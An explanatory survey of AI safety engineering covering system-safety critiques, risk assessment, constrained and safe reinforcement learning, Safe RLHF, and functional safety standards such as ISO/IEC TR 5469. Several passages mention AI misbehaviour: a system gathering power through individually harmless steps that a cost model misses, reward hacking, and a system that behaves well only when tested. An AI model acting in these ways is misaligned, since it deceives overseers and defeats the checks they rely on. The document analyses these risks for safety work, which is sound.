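In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that had circulated since 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. For safe exploration, they looked at companies that improve their driving software on public roads. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a lorry from the bright sky, and the crash killed its driver. The driver could have braked at any moment, so the car was interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport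 accidents in the US, partly blamed overreliance on automation. It found that the car's checks on the driver's hold on the steering wheel did not keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe concluded that people had stopped engaging with a safety feature that worked.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is Netflix, which exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. A subscriber sued. They point out that a company may know a design harms other people and go ahead because the company benefits. In such a case the system works as the company intended, so the harm isn't an accident as Amodei and colleagues define the word.

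Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built on its Watson system for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from patient records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change what the program recommended. The hospital dropped the program before any doctor relied on it to treat a patient.

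These are hand-picked cases, so they can show that the five problems leave something out, but not how often the omission matters. The Netflix case is also a little unfair, since *Concrete Problems* had listed privacy as a separate subject. The Tesla case is the strongest, because fixing the vision system and fixing the way the car monitors its driver are different jobs, and *Concrete Problems* has a category only for the vision system.

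Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops the criticism into a programme based on seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Dobbe objects that AI safety research concentrates on the model and its objective. For example, even if developers remove a statistical bias from software that predicts crime, police who already over-patrol certain districts will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version.

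Dobbe uses a process model to explain a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of what its actions do. The Dutch system could act, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards in its goal, and did not account for the effects of an accusation on a family, some of whom lost their homes. He thinks an analysis that included those effects would have led to a rule that families could contest the verdict.

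Amodei and colleagues never claimed that technical fixes were sufficient. They write that good methods against side effects would not replace extensive testing or designers' attention to each system's particular failures. System safety also leaves a gap. It is easy to write "keep liquid away from live equipment" in an STPA report, but a learned controller still has to recognise the equipment and obey the constraint. Dobbe concedes that building constraints into machine learning is notoriously hard, and that his strategies can't be applied as they stand. He hopes they will at least help people decide when not to use AI. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, took the same view in response to the International AI Safety Report.

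### What practitioners made of the methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked people in the industry whether they could use such methods. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. After asking about current practice, the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods and ten minutes discussing it. The order of the methods varied between interviews.

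One method was STPA, explained with a new surgical technique. The other was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), explained with a car tyre. An FMEA team lists the ways each part or step can go wrong and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it happens, and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a priority number. If a broken vase scores 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 and water in a socket scores 10 × 2 × 7 = 140, the team deals with the socket first. (Rismani and colleagues describe the third scale the other way round, which would push easily detected failures up the list.)

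The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would give structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA begins with people and losses, and noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. Their doubts were largely about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launches, and one manager said a company would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Another participant found it hard even to get colleagues to write down a model of the whole system, which is STPA's second step. Probabilities were also hard to estimate, and one researcher said that for some harms nobody knows whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%.

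They also asked how either method could work for a language model or image generator with no defined use. Rismani and colleagues examined image generators the following year in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023).

These were first impressions from people without safety training, and nobody carried out an analysis, so the study can't show whether the methods find real hazards. In a smaller study with eight participants, Martelaro and others had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

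### "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk"

Around 2017, a contributor to an online forum whose readers worried about extinction from AI proposed the term "AI accidents". The contributor argued that "AI risk" had come to mean a catastrophe caused by a misaligned machine, so a sceptic who cared about biased software or car crashes seemed to oppose reducing AI risk altogether. With "AI accidents", everyone could use a single scale, with a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner near the bottom and a misaligned superintelligence at the top. People would then disagree only about how far up the scale to worry. The contributor added that engineers talk about car accidents and bridge collapses, and would find "car risk" oddly vague.

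Some readers replied that the agreement would mean little. A researcher who wanted fewer self-driving car crashes would agree with preventing AI accidents, and somebody would count that as support for work on superintelligence. Others thought the word did not convey the scale of the danger, or that money meant for long-term work would go to ordinary computer science under a new label.

A more basic objection is that a disaster caused by a system pursuing its goal is not an accident. If a company hires a guard who robs it, nobody would call the robbery an accident, even though the company did not intend it. "Accident" suggests a chance event, which an engineer protects against by adding a spare part or a wider margin. Protecting against a system that looks for gaps in those defenses is closer to security. The word can be defended as referring to the designer's intentions, which is how *Concrete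 Problems in AI Safety* defines it, but that definition also covers the guard's robbery, and ordinary listeners will misunderstand it.

Leveson and Thomas avoid the dispute by telling analysts to keep words such as "unintended" and "accidental" out of their descriptions of hazards. The words are ambiguous, and a hazard should be a state of the system regardless of its cause. Liquid on live equipment is the same hazard whether it comes from a leak, a spiteful employee or a robot with a strange goal. They recommend STPA for security as well as safety. Their solution is limited because they advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over, and people who fear extinction from AI expect that a sufficiently capable machine would try to take that control away.

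### Risk assessment for frontier models

Since 2025 some researchers have tried to adapt the nuclear industry's methods to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo programme and was applied to American nuclear plants in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts trace the paths from a first fault to a disaster, estimate the probability of each step, and add up the probabilities of the paths.

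Failure probabilities are easy to get badly wrong. Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in a million. If 1 in 100 of the first pump's failures has a cause that also stops the backup, such as a flood, both fail about 11 times in a million (0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001)). Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

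*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, explains why the method is even harder to apply to language models. The classical version assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance. A language model works in open-ended surroundings, and the reasons for its behavior are hard to inspect. Its failures can also be harder to notice than a stopped pump, because a wrong answer may look right.

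The main adaptation is the "PRA for AI" framework that Wisakanto and colleagues set out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors examine aspects of the AI system, rather than a list of its parts, under four headings: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each aspect could lead to harm, including technical failure and harm to society, and combine their estimates in a report card. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the approach robust and defensible.

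Practitioners asked Rismani and colleagues what to do about a system without a defined use. Going through aspects is a reasonable answer, because a model has capabilities before anyone has chosen an application. It also gives assessors a systematic way to look for hazards. But assessors don't have failure records for a model as they do for a pump, so the number on the report card is a judgement.

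## Safe reinforcement learning: safety as a limit on cost

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning had worked on safe exploration for years before Amodei and colleagues listed it among their five problems in 2016. The field often treats safety as a number that a learning system must keep below a limit.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designer has to score the agent's performance but doesn't need to know how to do the task. The agent has to learn which actions score well, so it must sometimes try actions whose results it can't predict.

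### What the field meant by "safe"

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it matters to keep performance reasonable, respect safety constraints, or both. These requirements may apply during learning, during deployment, or throughout. The harm need not be physical or fall on people, and much of this work tries to protect the robot. Their earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tests a method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

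Their survey sorts the methods into two groups. Methods in the first group change the objective, because a policy with a good average return can still have terrible outcomes. In an example the survey takes from Heger, one policy returns 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while another always returns 310. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first policy, while a worst-case objective selects the second. But a worst-case objective can also make an agent so pessimistic about very rare events that it performs badly everywhere. Other methods subtract a penalty for variation in the return, though a policy with little variation can still be dangerous.

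Other methods keep the objective and change how the agent explores. An agent that learns purely by random trial must enter a bad state before it can classify the state as bad, and some methods learn the risk of a helicopter crash only by crashing repeatedly. García and Fernández conclude that an agent can't completely avoid bad states in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge. A teacher can supply that knowledge, for example by demonstrating safe flights or by advising the agent when it asks for help. Initial lessons alone are not enough to keep the agent safe, because it keeps exploring afterwards to improve on them.

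### A limit on average cost

The standard formula for safety as a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which researchers usually credit to Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is the mathematical description of the agent's world: its states, its actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost, which the designer records separately from the reward, and a limit d:

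maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, action B has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 1. If the agent picks A with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and its expected cost is 5p. The expected cost stays within the limit as long as p is at most 0.2. Expected reward rises with p, so the best policy picks A 20% of the time and has an expected reward of 4 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2.

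The usual way to solve such a problem is to penalise the agent for its costs. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost.

| Fine per unit of cost | Value of A after the fine | Value of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | Always A, which breaks the limit |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture, including 20% A |
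| 1.4 | 3 | 4 | Always B, which wastes the allowance |

The right multiplier is 1.2, which is also how much reward the agent gives up for safety when the limit is 1 instead of 2.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced test environments for constrained reinforcement learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving may be the best strategy. A designer who had to guess the fine would probably set it much too low or much too high. In constrained learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

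But the limit applies to the average cost, so in the worked example the agent still takes the costly action, A, one time in five while fully satisfying the constraint. That may be acceptable if A scuffs a floor, but not if it severs someone's hand. The limit has the same role as tolerable risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and likewise can't be derived from the mathematics. García and Fernández list the choice of limit as a drawback of the method, and add that the method doesn't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

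A designer can also limit the bad cases directly. The table applies several kinds of limit to the same two actions.

| What the designer limits | How often the agent may pick A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost: at most 1 | 20% | 5.20 |
| Average cost over the worst 10% of cases: at most 1 | 2% | 4.12 |
| Chance of a cost of 5: at most 1% | 1% | 4.06 |
| Any cost: never | 0% | 4.00 |

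Forbidding A outright reduces the agent's reward by 1.2, which is a small loss if A is dangerous. However, an agent that doesn't know the cost of A can only discover it by trying A.

### Staying inside a safe set

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has a stricter idea of safety. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the word to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. In this sense, safety means that bad things never happen. For a machine, the designer defines a set of safe states, and the machine is safe if it never leaves that set after starting inside it.

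The designer describes the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A control barrier function is an h for which the controller can always find a command that satisfies this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The machine may approach the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer. For example, suppose a cart must stay at least half a metre from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the cart's speed towards the wall in metres per second can't exceed h. At 2.5 metres from the wall it may do 2 metres per second, at 1 metre it may do 0.5, and at half a metre it must have stopped. (This assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. A heavy cart needs a stricter rule that allows for braking.)

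A learned controller can drive the cart as long as a filter checks its commands. If the controller outputs 3 metres per second at 2.5 metres from the wall, the filter sends the nearest permitted command, which is 2. If the controller outputs 1, the filter leaves the command alone. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller computes its speed, so the controller can be a neural network.

The proof depends on the model of the cart. Ames and colleagues note that noise and errors in the model can push a real machine out of its safe set, and that the same condition then drives it back. This helps if the cart has drifted too close to a wall, but not if it has gone over a cliff.

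Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, apply a similar idea to agents that move in discrete steps. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". A program then models the rule as a game against the environment, works out in advance the states from which the environment could force a violation, and produces a shield that keeps the agent out of them. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's choice only when it is unsafe.

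Looking ahead matters because the last safe moment to act often comes long before the accident. For example, suppose a car is driving toward a cliff on a road divided into squares. At each step, the car can change its speed by one square per step, and then it moves. At speed 3 with six squares left, it can hold its speed for one more step, because it can move 3, then 2, then 1, and stop at the edge. With five squares left, it must brake at once, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

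The shield's model of the road can be inexact as long as it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything that could happen on the real road. If the road is icy and the car loses speed only at every second step, a shield designed for dry tarmac will let the car go over. Alshiekh and colleagues agree with García and Fernández that exploration can avoid every bad state only with outside knowledge. Shielding puts that knowledge into the rule and the model, so it can protect the agent starting with its first step.

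Shielding also works on an existing policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box and overriding it only when a future violation would otherwise be certain. If designers build the rule into training instead, they may have to repeat the work whenever the rule, the task or the surroundings change.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's safety researchers entered the field in November 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, who had been the lead author of *Concrete Problems* three years earlier, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. Drawing on engineering practice, they argued that system safety keeps a system away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and that a constraint expresses this more naturally than a penalty mixed into the reward.

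They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses for three robots: a simple one that slides around on a plane, a small wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot had to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box into place while avoiding marked danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. A robot incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which it did something unsafe, whatever the cause. The courses changed at random so that the robot couldn't memorise a route.

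The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives the average results over the 18 courses with hazards, relative to PPO, an ordinary algorithm that ignored the costs. The middle column shows how far the robots exceeded the limit at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the limit | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
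| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with an adjustable fine | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with an adjustable fine | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The adjustable fine kept robots close to the limit but greatly reduced their reward. The reduction was largest for Doggo, which learned to walk when there was no limit but earned at most 5% of PPO's reward with an adjustable fine. CPO, or Constrained Policy Optimization, recalculates its penalty at every update and is meant to satisfy the limit throughout training. It obeyed the limit less well than the simpler methods did. Ray and colleagues, including Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, reported this as a surprise. These were first results, from three training runs for each course with settings that the team had tuned by hand.

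The number of unsafe steps is more troubling than the ranking. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a robot that kept exactly to the limit throughout could take 250,000 unsafe steps. These do no harm in a simulator, but OpenAI hoped eventually for a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the standard methods can't achieve this, because the agent must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They recommended methods that learn from stored experience or build a model of the world.

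People worried about more advanced AI objected that designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function, so constraints may only move the alignment problem somewhere else. Ray and colleagues replied that researchers could learn costs from human judgements, as they already did with rewards. They conjectured that learning would be easier if designers separated the "do"s from the "don't"s, since "do not physically strike a human" holds whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for making one product is little help in making another.

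This is a good argument for hazards that stay the same from job to job. It doesn't show that people can recognise every serious hazard, and the experiments didn't test whether they can, because Safety Gym's designers wrote all the costs.

### Safe RLHF

Researchers applied learned costs to language models four years later. Developers often adjust these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is safer but a detailed plan is more helpful.

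Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful text above zero and harmless text below it. The team then trained the language model to maximise reward under a limit on cost, using an adjustable penalty like those in Safety Gym.

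Dai and colleagues first required every response to score zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. Using an average matters more here than in Safety Gym, where a cost could never be negative. If nine harmless responses score −1 each and one very harmful response scores +8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The method includes a setting that forces the average lower, but a very harmless response can always offset a harmful one.

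The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and ran the process three times, with researchers attacking the model between rounds to find new weaknesses. On the team's own test prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Annotators also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The adjustable penalty did better than any of seven fixed ones.

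The measure of harm was less reliable. Annotators agreed on safety rankings 66.53% of the time, compared with 61.65% for a single combined preference. In the last round, the cost model correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. The limit applies only during training, not when people use the language model, and Dai and colleagues recommended adding checks before and after the model responds.

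Later researchers have mostly tried to strengthen the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu and colleagues object that Safe RLHF "lacks formal guarantees" that the trained model meets its limit. Their method bounds the chance that the model exceeds it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that handle images as well as text.

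*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the model generates its response. It also describes RAD, a method from Chittepu's group that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Research on robots has also moved beyond limiting the average, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work on limiting quantiles and tail risk alongside the Safety Gym paper. The older guarantees are still taught, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers constrained decision processes, shields and barrier functions in a single chapter.

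Most of these changes concern how reliably a system stays within a limit on a predefined cost. When that cost is learned, a high-confidence guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so it applies to real harm only to the extent that those scores are accurate.

### When one violation is final

An average is a reasonable target when losses are small and frequent, because the good runs make up for the bad ones. Suppose a designer gives a catastrophe a cost of one million and limits the average cost to 1 per run. The agent can then cause a catastrophe once in a million runs, on average, and stay within the limit. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million runs is about 63%. The designer could set a far stricter limit, but would then need a way to know that the agent met it.

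The adjustable fine can't account for a catastrophe the agent has never experienced, because the algorithm estimates average cost from the agent's experience. The estimate stays well below the limit, so the algorithm lowers the fine. A simulator would help if it included the catastrophe. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be hardest to build where AI interacts with people, as it does in most stories about losing control of AI.

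Learning the cost from human judgements can miss harm that is spread over several actions. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge one response at a time, and they list the restriction to single exchanges as a limitation. An AI system that was gathering power might open an account, copy a file and send a polite email, and an annotator could fairly label each action safe. A cost model trained on such labels would score the whole sequence as harmless. Training also pushes the system towards whatever the cost model scores too low, which makes its 14% misclassification rate more serious.

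Barrier functions and shields suit a loss that can happen only once, since they forbid the unsafe state instead of penalizing it. They also apply to an AI system today wherever someone can write the rule down, such as a rule that a training computer must never connect to an outside network. But nobody knows how to write a barrier function h that is positive for every state of the world in which people remain in control. The shield's model would have to be conservative about everything the system could affect, including people it might persuade. Such a model would probably forbid most useful actions, and a looser one could miss a way for people to lose control.

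Another definition of safety in this field is closer to the fear of extinction. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, describe unsafe choices as those that cause an "irrecoverable loss", such as a broken machine or a threat to life. Moldovan and Abbeel had earlier restricted an agent to states from which it could return to its starting point with a user-chosen probability. Ray and colleagues rejected reversibility as a general standard because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A factory robot, for example, can't undo a weld. A rule that forbade only losses humanity could not recover from would avoid this objection, but the agent, or whoever writes its model, would have to predict those losses without ever having seen one.

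## Functional safety standards and machine learning, from IEC 61508 to ISO/IEC TR 5469

A filter or shield can keep a learned controller within limits because it is ordinary software that engineers can check. Machine builders also want to use machine learning in the protection itself, such as a neural network that monitors camera images and stops a robot when someone comes too close. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic protection, such a network would be part of a safety function, but the standard gives its designer little guidance. In 2024, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged.

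### "Not recommended" above SIL 1

The software part of IEC 61508 has tables that give a recommendation for each technique at each safety integrity level (SIL). The table for software architecture includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means using AI to work out a response when something in the system goes wrong. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and lists it as not recommended at every higher level. A designer may still use it after justifying it to the assessor.

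SIL 1 is the lowest level, so the table discourages AI in the functions that matter most. Analog Devices treats the entry as guidance on all AI, although the entry concerns fault correction, which a network that recognises people doesn't do. The designer of such a network has no better guidance. According to TR 5469, established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it.

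Engineers were once wary of ordinary software for similar reasons. Lundteigen (2026) writes in *Functional Safety*, her course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that before the 1980s safety logic ran on simple relays, whose behaviour was easy to follow. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was harder to verify and too easy to change, and that a fault could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered it. There was no accepted way of writing safety-critical programs, and IEC 61508 came out of the industry's efforts to agree on one.

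The same worries arose early about AI. John Fox, whose 1993 warning about formal proofs MIRI later quoted, worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists such as doctors. A rule for choosing a drug can be correct as written and still harm a patient with an allergy that nobody considered. In 2003 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, at the University of York, proposed safety criteria for neural networks. McDermid and Daffey (2018), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence and its role in Autonomy*, surveyed historical and recent work on assessing the safety of AI, particularly for ships. They thought many of the problems were the same in every industry, though compliance with standards varied. For all these engineers, a safe AI system was one fit for a particular job, such as advising a doctor or steering a ship.

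### What a trained network lacks

IEC 61508 expects developers to specify each safety function, trace every requirement through the design, and test the result. In the earlier robot arm example, the specification could be a single line, "stop if a person is within 1.84 metres". An engineer can find the code that implements this line and test it on both sides of the limit.

With a neural network, training images largely replace the specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian on the road. To make this requirement precise, developers would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. A network can't learn what is missing from its data and may learn the rest imperfectly.

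Tracing a requirement is also difficult in a neural network. In conventional software, each hazard usually has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test separately. If a network often misses people who are crouching, its developers can add pictures of crouching people and retrain it, but this changes the whole network and may make it worse at noticing people carrying boxes.

Ordinary test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. IEC 61508 includes measures such as running every branch of a program, so that tests cover both the case where a person is within 1.84 metres and the case where nobody is. A neural network typically has no such branches and does much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty floor can run nearly all the code without showing whether the network would recognise a person.

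These difficulties concern the trained model. The software libraries that run it are conventional code, and TR 5469 leaves them to the existing standards.

### Three classes and six levels of use

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can justify relying on it:

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer set by hand can belong here.
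- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be.

It also sorts AI by its role. The examples in the table are invented and concern a warehouse robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that triggers the stop |
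| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that makes decisions | A program that helps write the code for the stop |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that makes none | A program that helps write the code for the lens report |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that chooses the robot's route |
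| D | Isolated from the safety system | A label reader on a separate computer |

Existing standards are enough for class I at every level, and for all three classes at level D. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. The committee knew of no adequate methods for class III at those levels. Only AI at level D may keep learning while in use.

Level C matters because AI can make protection inadequate without changing it. Suppose the robot's stop has the same figures as the earlier example that required SIL 3. A new route planner then sends the robot through busier aisles, and dangerous situations become ten times as common. The protection must now fail on no more than 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005 of the occasions when it is needed, which requires SIL 4.

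### Assessing a network that stops a robot

One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse and stops when something gets too close. The assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. **Find the learned part.** Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything in view is. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close and signals the motor to stop. Only the network and its estimates need special treatment.
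2. **Determine its role.** The network is at level A1, because its output decides whether the truck stops.
3. **List the properties it needs.** The designer asks, for example, how the requirements in existing standards for safety sensors apply to the network, what happens if this warehouse looks different from those in the training images, and how much an ageing camera would change the results.
4. **Choose methods and pass marks.** The designer defines a correct output, measures errors in single pixels, whole images and sequences of images, and decides in advance when testing is complete. Independent reviewers check the results.
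5. **Assign the class.** The committee found methods for each property, so it put the network in class II.

Much of the work is choosing test data. The data should include enough varied examples of every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis, and the network's output should stay stable when an image changes slightly. Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. If lighting, clothing, posture, floor and distance can each take four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones cover every pair of values for any two factors. However, a network might miss a person only when dim light, dark clothes and crouching occur together, and a set chosen to cover pairs may not include that case. An annex to TR 5469, drawn mainly from a Japanese guideline, therefore suggests covering pairs for moderate requirements and considering larger combinations when the risk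 is more severe.

To be 95% confident that the network misses a person in no more than 1 encounter in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 tests without a miss. A network that missed exactly that often would pass them all with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble encounters in the warehouse, so 3,000 pictures of one worker in one aisle would not be enough.

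The class II label means only that the committee could name suitable methods. It comes with no evidence that this network would pass them. TR 5469 does not match its classes to SILs, and according to its annex, ensuring robustness in machine learning is still difficult.

A designer can avoid much of this work by taking the network out of the safety function. If a conventional laser scanner can stop the truck by itself, the network can plan the truck's movements at level C. TR 5469 also gives the option of using conventional software to keep a learned controller within safe limits, and cites Ames and colleagues' paper on control barrier functions. A second network is a less certain safeguard, because two networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same person. The committee suggests using different teams, data and hardware for the two networks.

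Human supervisors can also make matters worse. In one example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because its cautious driving seems unreasonable. The off-switch game allowed for the same kind of human error.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

According to IEC, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part is still current. The committee responsible has been reviewing the entry on AI fault correction, and a draft of the new software part, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, came out in February. The draft adopts the idea of classes and, according to BSI, applies to class I algorithms directly and to class II algorithms in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope includes no similar provision for class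 III.

TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and, as a technical specification rather than a technical report, can set requirements. ISO/IEC (2024) registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a new project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples. The series covers all types of AI unless it states otherwise, with more detail on machine learning. Developers should use it alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, so at least that part was unfinished in the spring. If TS 22440 is not ready when the new edition of IEC 61508 appears, designers will have a standard that allows class II algorithms but lacks the requirements that go with them.

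In 2019 EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, began joint work on a machine learning standard for aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

### What these documents leave out

TR 5469's method needs a particular machine and a particular hazardous event, though the report does not exclude general-purpose models by name. Somebody who built a language model into the warehouse truck could assess it the same way as the depth network, and would probably have to put it in class III. The report has no procedure for assessing the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The committee explains that a loosely defined purpose causes trouble because engineers define a safety function by reference to a specification, and if the specification is vague, even the tolerable level of safety becomes hard to state.

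*Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a short paper from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, gives a different kind of explanation, that current technologies have reached only "relatively low levels of narrow AI". That might once have justified leaving out more capable systems, but it is no longer accurate.

The committee explains more clearly why it leaves out most deliberate attacks by people, saying that existing security standards already cover ordinary break-ins. TR 5469 discusses inputs designed to fool a neural network, such as stickers on a road sign, but leaves controlling malicious attackers to others. The draft of IEC 61508 still excludes precautions against unauthorised people. BSI says TS 22440 will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

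TR 5469 treats misbehaviour by the AI system itself only as a design fault. The committee's example of reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a camera rewarded for detecting people. The camera learns to follow the same people around and may miss an emergency elsewhere. The committee suggests using an independent system to check whether the rewards were deserved. TR 5469 does not cover a system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Such a system would undermine the statistical argument for the warehouse truck, because 3,000 successful tests would reveal little about how the truck would behave afterwards.

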